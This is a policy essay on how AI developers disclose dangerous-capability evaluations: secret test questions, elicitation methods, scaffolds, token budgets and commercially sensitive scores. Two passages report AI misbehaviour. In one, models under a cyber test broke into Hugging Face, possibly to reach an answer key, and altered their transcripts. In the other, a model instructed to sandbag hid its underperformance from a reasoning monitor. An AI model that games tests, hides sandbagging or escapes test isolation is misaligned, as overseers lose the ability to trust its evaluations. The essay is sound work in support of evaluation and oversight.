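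Test makers also have options between full publication and full secrecy. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that they set aside a random share of the questions at the start, and release them separately or only to people who agree not to redistribute them. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the reserved ones, it has probably seen the published ones before. The paper also recommends adding a canary, a unique string of text that makes the test easier to find in training data. Both measures take little effort if test makers plan for them, but they suit only questions that are safe to publish.

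### Do hidden questions hide weak tests?

The best argument against secret questions is that outsiders can't check them for flaws. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that a model can solve some genetic-sequence benchmarks using simple features such as sequence length. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the model understands biology, and readers can't detect the problem from the score.

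Faults in test questions can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a widely used coding test. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the 500-problem set. OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some were practically impossible to solve. The rate for the whole test could be much lower, because OpenAI selected problems that its model struggled with, but the roughly 82 faulty problems it found still make up about 16% of the test.

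A developer whose model fails a test of whether it can help with biological weapons has much less reason to investigate than a coding company whose model fails a coding test, because the low score makes the model easier to release. If the test is secret, faults that lower the score could go unnoticed for years.

ProtocolQA shows how parts of a test can become secret without any danger to justify it. This part of LAB-Bench tests whether a model can identify fixes for errors introduced into published laboratory protocols. The version in the Code World Model report has 82 multiple-choice questions. For its o3 model report, OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues say that such changes can improve a test, but they cite this one as an example of a company modifying a public benchmark without clearly explaining the changes.

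OpenAI disclosed the format change, and the original questions are public, so this is a fairly mild case. But the new format needs new grading rules, and its scores can't be fairly compared with scores on the original version. The change also doesn't remove contamination, because a model that memorized the original answer can still write it down.

OpenAI kept using the test, listing "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" in its system cards for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5 Instant. Its own advice on third-party evaluations points toward fuller reporting. For a controlled comparison between systems, OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks and scoring fixed and reporting both.

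Outsiders had trouble telling whether OpenAI's new version of ProtocolQA was a weak test. The case doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding one, and the new version may well have been better than the old one. Publishing a few converted questions with their grading rules would have helped a great deal, and there was no security reason to withhold them because the original questions were already public.

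When test questions really are dangerous, it helps if an independent organization writes the test and several developers use it. Developers then can't tailor the questions to their own models, and different teams are more likely to notice faults in the test when they get odd results. A private test written and used by only one company deserves more suspicion.

### A sensitive trial that published its design

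*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers can publish from a study of a dangerous subject. The study tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the safety classifiers off. The participants then worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

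The researchers replaced the dangerous work with five safer tasks, such as growing cells and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. They chose unrelated materials, so completing every task wouldn't give anyone a dangerous product. This let them publish the exact criteria for success. For example, participants passed the first task if they measured small volumes of liquid to within 5%.

On the three core tasks together, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a pooled estimate, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

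Hong and colleagues published enough detail for readers to see why these results are only mildly reassuring. They had expected success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also disclosed that they lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the study ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. A summary that reported only "no significant difference" would have concealed these details.

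The analysis plan and the code are public too. The researchers do not list the chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks they collected as available. The logs would help settle whether the models gave bad advice or the beginners asked for help badly. Hong and colleagues report some of both. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But the logs could contain personal information and possibly dangerous advice, so it would make more sense to show them to a few vetted researchers than to publish them.

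An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on that board. One representative doesn't commit the Forum's members, but this suggests that their cautious approach is compatible with publishing a detailed account.

Researchers have published alarming results as well as reassuring ones. Zhang and colleagues found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They argued that silence would make it harder to develop safeguards, so they published the aggregate results and left out anything instructional. Both studies used models from 2025, so their numbers are a poor guide to today's models, but their approach to publication doesn't depend on which models they used.

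Harmless substitutes make a study less realistic. Hong and colleagues didn't test whether people could obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, which might be the hardest parts. A government that needed to know would have to commission a more sensitive study and keep more of it secret.

### Are cyber tasks different?

Unlike most biological tasks, a cyber task can become safe to publish. Suppose a model is tested on breaking into a web server through a flaw that nobody has fixed. The task and its solution would directly help attackers, so the developer should report the flaw to the server's maker and keep both private. Once most users have installed a fix, publishing them adds much less risk. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar rule for flaws in AI models and suggests 12 months as a possible time limit.

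Many cyber tests don't involve unknown flaws, so danger is a weak reason to keep them secret. OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, include capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles with a hidden string to find, and CVE-Bench, named after the public catalog of known software flaws. When Li and colleagues asked experts which WMDP questions were sensitive, most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so the cyber questions didn't get the extra round of checks. But those were multiple-choice questions, and a working attack on unpatched software would need much more care.

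Publishing the solution to a test question can be unsafe even after a fix is released. Hospitals and factories may run old equipment for years without updating it, and an attacker could use the solution against them. Before publishing, a developer should consider how many systems are still exposed.

Fixing a flaw also makes the task less useful as a test, because the fix may reveal the answer. Angulo and colleagues describe coding tests in which the project's history contained the fix, so a model could look it up. A developer should therefore usually wait to publish the details until it has retired the test, even if most users install the fix before then.

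A model good enough to pass a cyber test may also be good enough to steal the answers, even if they are kept from the public. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cyber test at the time. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether the attack reached an answer key or was aimed at the scoring system. Readers of a cyber assessment need to know in general terms how the developer isolated the test. Because the transcripts in this case had been altered, readers also need to know whether the developer checked for a break-out by some means other than the model's transcript.

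## Should the methods that draw out a model's abilities be secret?

Even someone who had read every question in a test couldn't interpret the score without knowing how the testers ran the model. Developers have a better commercial case for keeping these methods secret than for any other part of the assessment. But readers can learn most of what they need from a few facts, such as how many attempts the model had and how long it could work on each, and publishing those facts reveals little about the methods.

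### How testers draw out an ability

A released model refuses many dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Developers therefore often also test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, which is much better evidence than a refusal that the model can't run one.

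If testers use the ordinary version, they have to decide how to count refusals, which can change the score a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how that people normally learn only by doing the work. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% threshold that OpenAI took from experts' answers. With every refusal counted as correct, it scored 90%. Those percentages work out to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers, so leaving out the refusals would give 86%. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, leaves refusals out.

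Removing refusals can also damage a model's other abilities, but the results for Astra were mixed. On predicting how mutations change a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. The helpful-only version did slightly better on a task about which viruses can enter which cells. Testing both versions is safest, and OpenAI did so here.

The next step is prompting, where small differences in the instructions can change what a test measures. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The instructions didn't mention that exactly one would. Astra scored 0%. If only an answer naming that one protein counted, a model that knew there was one and guessed at random would have scored about 20%. The zero may reflect how many proteins Astra picked more than its grasp of biology. OpenAI left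 the number out to rule out shortcuts, but readers can spot the problem only because it described the instructions.

Testers then give the model tools, such as web search and a place to run code, and a scaffold to organize the work. In the simplest common scaffold, called ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and using a tool until it finishes. In a more elaborate scaffold, the model might write a plan, carry it out in steps and review its progress. Testers also set a budget, usually a limit on time or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

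Evaluators can let the model try each task several times, and they can fine-tune it on tasks similar to those in the test. Fine-tuning takes more work than writing a prompt, but it is important for any model whose weights the developer might publish or a thief might steal, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model too.

### What repeated attempts do to a score

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts at some task. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 22 attempts, the chance passes 90%. A developer could accurately report a 10% success rate for a model that would eventually succeed for almost anyone who kept trying.

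A test has many tasks, though, and an average of 10% could describe two different models. One might have a 10% chance on each of 100 tasks, while another always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the others. With ten attempts at each task, the first model would solve about 65 tasks at least once, and the second would still solve only ten. Most real models probably fall in between, so a reader who knows only the single-attempt average can't work out how many tasks a model would solve with more attempts. The developer would also have to publish the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, and how many attempts it had.

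An attacker also has to recognize when an attempt has succeeded. Someone breaking into a server can usually tell, so ten attempts give them ten chances. But if they have ten versions of a laboratory procedure and only one is correct, they may have to test them all in the lab.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can write attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in a browser. OpenAI gives Astra five attempts at each flaw and awards full marks for that flaw if any attempt gets the software to run the attacker's own code. OpenAI needed only a few sentences to explain this rule. The rule is sensible for software, but in biology it would overstate how much a novice could get out of the model.

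### How much the methods change scores

Some of the best recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than most published tests allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

The larger budget raised scores by about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It made almost no difference on a medical test, and little on two software tests whose usual budgets were already large. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so the averages are rough. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points.

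McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. They gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. A developer that reports "repeated attempts" should therefore explain whether the model got feedback and who picked the final answer.

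The institute also had results for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles. All ten were still improving at the maximum budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, so we can't tell from these results how much higher the scores would have gone. If a developer stopped at a much smaller budget and published a single score, readers might easily mistake it for the limit of the model's ability.

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success rates on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a simple scaffold, but the gap has since narrowed. The institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference, or whether scaffold builders haven't yet caught up with the newest models.

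In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning scaffolds may have done work that a model would normally do for itself.

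On the harder tasks, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a structured scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds. Developers therefore can't assume that poor elicitation will matter less as their models improve.

More time can make up for a weaker scaffold, at least on some tasks. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on designing electronic circuits. With GPT-5.6 Sol, scores across five scaffolds ranged from 56% to 72% after two hours, but only from 80% to 86% after six. The extra four hours added between 14 and 20 points for each of five model setups.

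But extra time helped only when the testers had set the model to reason hard. In every failed run on the lowest setting, the model made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. A tester could therefore accurately report giving a model six hours even if the model used less than one. Any account of the budget should include the reasoning setting.

None of these scaffold comparisons involved weapons, so the exact figures may not carry over to a dangerous capability assessment. But the comparisons show that changing the setup can move a model across a threshold.

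### The case for secrecy

A scaffold can be a product or an important part of one. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to handle jobs long enough to fill the model's working memory. Codex used to compress the earlier work into a summary, which could leave out why a repair had failed. Astra can now keep notes and search its earlier messages.

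However, little of this has to be secret. On the same page, OpenAI tells potential customers what the feature does and roughly how it works, so it could give the same level of detail about a similar scaffold in a model report.

The security argument for secrecy is that methods that draw out a model's full abilities in a test may also do so in an attack. OpenAI states that Astra can find unknown software flaws and develop new ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access", so the tools are part of what makes it dangerous. A team might spend weeks working out which tools to connect, how to divide up the work and how to recover from mistakes. If the team published its code, a less skilled criminal could use it without doing that work.

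This argument is strongest for cyberattacks, because a scaffold can carry out much of the attack itself, whereas in biology somebody still has to do the laboratory work. The argument is also stronger for models that anyone can download, since an attacker can run the published scaffold on them without getting past the developer's filters and account checks.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that disclosing "model enhancements", its term for methods such as scaffolding and fine-tuning, may help malicious actors by drawing attention to dangerous capabilities. But the score already draws attention to those capabilities. Once a developer has announced that its model matched experts in virology, adding that the model had web search and five attempts is unlikely to give anybody a new idea. Disclosing an unusual method might, for example if the developer found that a particular database made the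 model much more dangerous.

### Why a low score needs more explanation than a high one

If testers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, a high score proves that a model can do something, whatever methods they used. A low score shows only that the testers didn't get the model to do it with the methods they tried. OpenAI describes its results as a "lower bound" and acknowledges that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more ability. Starace notes that METR treats its published estimates of how long a task models can complete in much the same way.

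This is honest, but a lower bound can't by itself support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Readers also need reason to believe that the true ability isn't much higher than the score, and the main reason available is that capable people tried hard to raise the score and failed. If the developer keeps those efforts secret, readers can't judge them.

METR disclosed that it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less tuning for the others. This disclosure doesn't help anyone build a scaffold, but readers can infer from it that METR may have underestimated the other models' abilities by more.

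Even a full account of the testers' methods wouldn't rule out the possibility that the model deliberately did badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning detected the underperformance on fewer than 11% of the questions involved. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that hid its underperformance. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms in real assessments. But the result is a reason for developers to report whether they looked for signs of underperformance, as well as how hard they tried to raise the score.

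Another argument against secrecy is that many good methods are already public. McFadyen and colleagues ran most of their tests with a simple ReAct scaffold built in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. Giving the model more tokens requires money but no secret knowledge. Starace published the code, settings and logs for all three scaffolds. A developer that used a standard public scaffold has almost no reason to hide which one it used.

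The circuit-design results also weaken the security argument. If scaffolds score within a few points of one another after six hours, a patient attacker may not need the best one. But readers can also do without the code on such tasks, provided they know whether the developer stopped after two hours.

### What the experts disagreed about

According to the Frontier Model Forum, many of the experts behind the three reporting tiers argued that developers should publicly disclose the model enhancements they use for elicitation, but there was "not sufficient consensus" to put this information in the public tier. The Forum doesn't report how many experts took each side or which of them worked for developers, so the disagreement could have been an even split or a few firm objections.

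As a compromise, the Forum suggested in a footnote that a developer might publish an estimate of the effort, such as the hours its staff spent, and general principles, such as the use of tools. It would share anything more detailed only with trusted networks or keep it private.

Disclosing only the hours spent and the principles used is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it leaves out too much. Suppose a team spends 500 hours on prompts and tools but stops every run after 100,000 tokens because the test is expensive. "500 hours, with tool use" sounds thorough, but the model may have run out of tokens on most tasks. Disclosing the token limit would reveal the problem, and the limit is no more sensitive than the hours.

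McCaslin and colleagues ask for considerably more in STREAM's three criteria on elicitation. On each, a report can earn partial credit for a minimal account or full credit for a more complete one.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether one was identical to the released model, and whether safeguards were on | Also an estimate of how much the released model's abilities differ, if the developer tested only other versions |
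| Safeguards during the test | Which were active, and whether the testers tried to get around them | Also how hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation methods | A list covering prompts, ways of sampling answers, tools, scaffolds and any fine-tuning | Detailed descriptions, including the fine-tuning data, how the testers designed their prompts, and limits on time or tokens |

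These demands are limited. A developer that used an open-source scaffold only has to name it, and should give example prompts if possible. For sensitive details, the developer can rely on an outside attestation, as it can elsewhere in STREAM.

McCaslin and colleagues require developers to report limits on time and tokens only for full credit, so a developer could meet the minimum by listing its methods without those limits. The measurements from 2026 suggest that such a list can be quite misleading, and the limits take only one line to report. It would make more sense to include them in the minimum and leave the detailed description of the fine-tuning data for full credit.

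STREAM and the Forum disagree most about the fine-tuning data. STREAM calls for a description of the dataset, because "custom fine-tuning" could mean anything from a few sample answers to months of specialized training. The Forum would keep the specific data private. A developer could largely satisfy both by publishing the number of examples, the type of task and who wrote them. Readers could then judge whether the training suited the test without seeing the examples themselves.

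Companies can still share the detailed methods with outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators could interpret and check reported results more accurately if they knew how the company had tested its model. They acknowledge that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest precautions including confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and reading rooms on the company's premises.

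Evaluators may need this help because they have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which is less time than METR spent tuning scaffolds for two models. An evaluator can't develop a method as good as the developer's from scratch in that time. Unless the developer shares what it has learned, a low score from the evaluator would add little to the developer's own score.

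### Does secrecy protect safety or an advantage?

In 2024, a critic of AI companies' testing argued that developers might keep elicitation techniques secret to preserve their advantage, but that sharing them seemed safe. The critic thought secrecy hardly mattered yet because developers' methods looked basic. Anthropic acknowledged that year that some of its tests had not used even simple techniques, such as taking the best of several answers.

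Some methods have become much more powerful since then. With an experimental scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task where the threshold was 100-fold, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card. The models are more dangerous too. The UK AI Security Institute found that in early 2024 they completed apprentice-level cyber tasks only about 10% of the time, so even a very good scaffold could have added only limited capability. A scaffold built to maximize Astra's performance in a cyber test could do far more harm.

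Safety is therefore a better reason for withholding scaffold code than it was in 2024, at least for cyberattacks. But it doesn't explain vagueness about other details. OpenAI introduces its capability tests for Astra by saying that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". For some tests, it also specifies the tools, the number of attempts or the use of a helpful-only version. If it can safely publish those details for some tests, it could probably do so for most.

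Anthropic has also published token budgets. A few days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it corrected one section, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Such a change could matter a lot to readers, since FrontierMath scores rose by about 12 points when McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from one million to ten million tokens. Anthropic evidently thought the detail worth correcting and did not mind competitors seeing it.

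### Which details are worth publishing

Readers can learn a lot about a score from some details that reveal almost nothing useful to competitors or attackers. Other details are useful mainly to someone who wants to copy the method.

| Detail | What readers learn | What a competitor or attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and treatment of refusals | Whether a low score could be due to refusals | Almost nothing |
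| Number of attempts, feedback and choice of answer | Whether occasional successes count | Almost nothing |
| Time, tokens and reasoning setting | Whether the model had room to finish | A rough idea of the cost |
| Tools and type of scaffold | Whether an attacker could have built something better | Little, unless a tool is unusual |
| Staff hours | How hard the testers tried | Almost nothing |
| Exact prompts | Whether the wording held the model back | Possibly a way around refusals |
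| Scaffold code | How to reproduce the result | Possibly a product or an attack tool |
| Fine-tuning data | Whether the training suited the test | Possibly dangerous knowledge |

Whether to publish the exact prompts is the hardest question. Most prompts are harmless, and the protein test shows that one missing fact in the instructions can make a score hard to interpret. But a summary of what the model was told about the task would usually reveal such a problem. A developer does have a good reason to keep prompts that overcome refusals private for as long as those prompts still work.

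A developer with a valuable private scaffold could also run the same test with a public one and publish both scores. It would describe the public setup in full so that outsiders with access to the questions and a comparable version of the model could repeat that part. Outsiders could also compare the two scores to see how much the private scaffold added. A large difference would mean that the model's abilities depend heavily on methods they can't see, and that somebody else might find an even better one.

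## Do capability scores reveal product plans?

Publishing the number of attempts or the token limit helps readers only if the developer also publishes the score. The main argument for withholding a score is commercial, and it is strongest for a model that the public can't use yet. A rival that learned the score might work out how good the model is, when it is likely to go on sale, and which training methods produced it. The rival could then launch its own model sooner, or move staff and computing power to the methods that seem to work.

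### Released, internal and unfinished models

Once a model is on sale, keeping its capability scores secret protects almost nothing, because competitors can test the model themselves and already know its launch date. They can't test a version without safeguards, but they could learn little from that version's score about what the company will sell next.

If only a company's own staff use a model, outsiders cannot test it. Competitors would learn from a published score how far the company has got. They would learn less about when or whether it will launch the model, because a company may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it.

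A model still in training may not have a meaningful score yet, so early disclosure would consist mostly of forecasts and plans. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could share before training begins, including the expected dates, computing power and capability level. Belfield expects companies to worry that competitors could use the dates to guess release dates, performance and costs, and might change their own plans to launch first. That worry is reasonable because the date on which a company expects to finish training is part of its product plan, while a score is at most a clue to that plan.

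Several such facts together also reveal more than each does alone. Belfield points out that a government could check a predicted capability level against the length of the training run, the computing power and the amount of data. A competitor could make the same comparison. Some of this information is hard to hide, since satellite data can often show how a large computing cluster gets its energy.

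### What the developers say

Developers have made parts of this argument. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the company's internal measurements of training progress "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

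In late 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

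These statements defend secrecy about a company's position, its computing power and its methods. None mentions launch dates, which appear in Belfield's account of what companies may think. In Brussels, the developers' side attacked early forecasts of a model's abilities for a different reason, calling them premature and misleading.

Anthropic's reason is partly about safety. If very fast progress is dangerous, publishing a technique that speeds up every other lab does harm, regardless of the effect on Anthropic's profits. This is a good reason to withhold techniques but a weaker one to withhold scores, because a rival who sees a score learns that something worked but not what it was.

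### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's loss record

The measurements OpenAI published on November 22, 2026 concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and record the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. The average is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%, because e^−0.7 is about 0.50.

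OpenAI gave loss figures for 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses by date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which METR plotted but left out of the calculation.

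Outsiders could therefore tell from little more than a list of losses and dates that OpenAI's pretraining had sped up sharply, and roughly when. They learned more by combining the list with other facts. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training.

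*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. A competitor who had seen both models' losses and scores before o3 came out would have learned that it could build a much better model without better pretraining. Developers have good reason to fear that kind of inference, but the competitor would have needed both measures, because the capability scores alone wouldn't have shown where the gain came from.

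In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) tried to reconstruct OpenAI's schedule from public remarks by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and outside estimates of how long large training runs take. The commenter guessed that OpenAI had solved a long-running pretraining problem by about March 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and made its training runs larger in steps. On this account, the first of the new base models came five or six months before the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra. A competitor might use an interval like that to predict the next launch.

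gw doesn't claim that this story is definitely true, and most of it rests on information that was public before OpenAI released its chart. It also competes with other explanations. The losses alone can't settle whether OpenAI was catching up after old troubles or had found a lasting way to improve faster.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates. That chart would help readers, including competitors, distinguish better methods from larger training runs, so OpenAI could reasonably publish the losses and keep the compute figures secret.

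Competitors also can't easily use the figures to see who is ahead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the Anthropic models' loss per token. The test text is also OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions further doubts, including the small amount of test text and a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. If the measurements are sound, the public can still use such a series to see how fast a company is improving on its own past models.

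Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4. But the later stages of training can add a great deal of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that at a fixed loss, the capability scores of downloadable models still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). The result may not apply to the leading companies, but a rival who relied on loss to predict how strong a finished product would be could be wrong by a wide margin.

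### Anthropic's unreleased models

Anthropic redacted a lot from METR's assessment, but it let METR publish capability scores for several models that Anthropic hadn't released. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR's chart gives the models labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4", and shows a date for each.

The labels didn't hide much. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones and took them to be different versions of the same underlying models. dprkay assumed a third belonged to the Mythos family because of its high score and its timing. The first two guesses relied more on dates than on scores. These are only guesses, but a competitor could make them too.

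METR needed the dates to measure the pace of progress, so it could hardly have removed them. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, although other plausible assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR could have published those figures without the chart, but then nobody else could have tried a different fit. dprkay redrew the chart and found that a one-time jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data quite well.

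The scores of released models can also hint at methods. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist noted that Anthropic's public models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024 when reasoning models appeared. The blogger asked why this shouldn't be the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic later. If so, anyone could have guessed the technique from public scores alone, though knowing it in broad terms is far from enough to copy it.

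Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so its choices are useful evidence. It released the scores and dates of unreleased models. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might slow its research down. Apparently it thought competitors would gain less from the scores than from that analysis. It might still have objected to publishing scores for every model as soon as staff began using it.

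### How much each form of disclosure reveals

Suppose a model in internal use scores 76 on a cyberattack test, and the developer has said it will add safeguards at 80. The developer has options between publishing the 76 immediately and saying nothing.

| What the developer publishes | What a rival learns | What other readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score at once | How good the model is at this kind of task | Nothing |
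| A band, such as 70–80 | Roughly how good it is | Changes within the band |
| Whether it crossed the threshold | That the score is below 80 | How close the model came, and how fast scores are rising |
| The exact score six months later | Little that it can still use | Time to prepare |

Reporting only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold gives readers what seems to be the most important result and reveals very little to rivals. This works well when the model is far from the threshold, but it can easily mislead readers when the model is close.

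For example, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

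METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public version wouldn't have known the question was so close. It is hard to see what a competitor would have gained from reading "about 2, and possibly more" instead of "not yet 2".

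A developer that reports only thresholds should therefore add how close the model came to the threshold and how uncertain the measurement is. In the example above, it could write that the model scored within five points of the threshold and that repeated runs varied by about five points. Reporting a band of scores helps less if the edge of the band falls on the threshold, because readers then can't tell a score of 71 from a score of 79.

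Delaying publication protects a launch better than blurring the score, since a plan stops being secret once the company has carried it out. The difficulty is choosing when the delay ends. If a developer may wait until it releases the model, it never has to publish anything about a model it keeps for internal use. A fixed delay that starts when most of the company's staff get access would avoid this. METR used that date in its assessment to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, so at least one developer already records it.

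### Publishing when it suits the developer

Developers often publicize their models' abilities voluntarily. Google's 2025 statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks is a weak example, because competitors could soon test the model themselves.

OpenAI disclosed much more on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so any competitor could calculate that it had made progress on roughly 9% of them. A score on a laboratory troubleshooting test would have revealed far less about what the model could do.

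Google DeepMind has also described its internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that the index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. The company thus disclosed the cause of an improvement as well as the improvement itself, though most rivals probably already knew that more compute helps.

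This makes it hard to believe that any hint about an unreleased model does serious commercial damage. But a company that volunteers information chooses which model to discuss, which measure to report and when to report it, and a legal duty to disclose would take away much of that choice.

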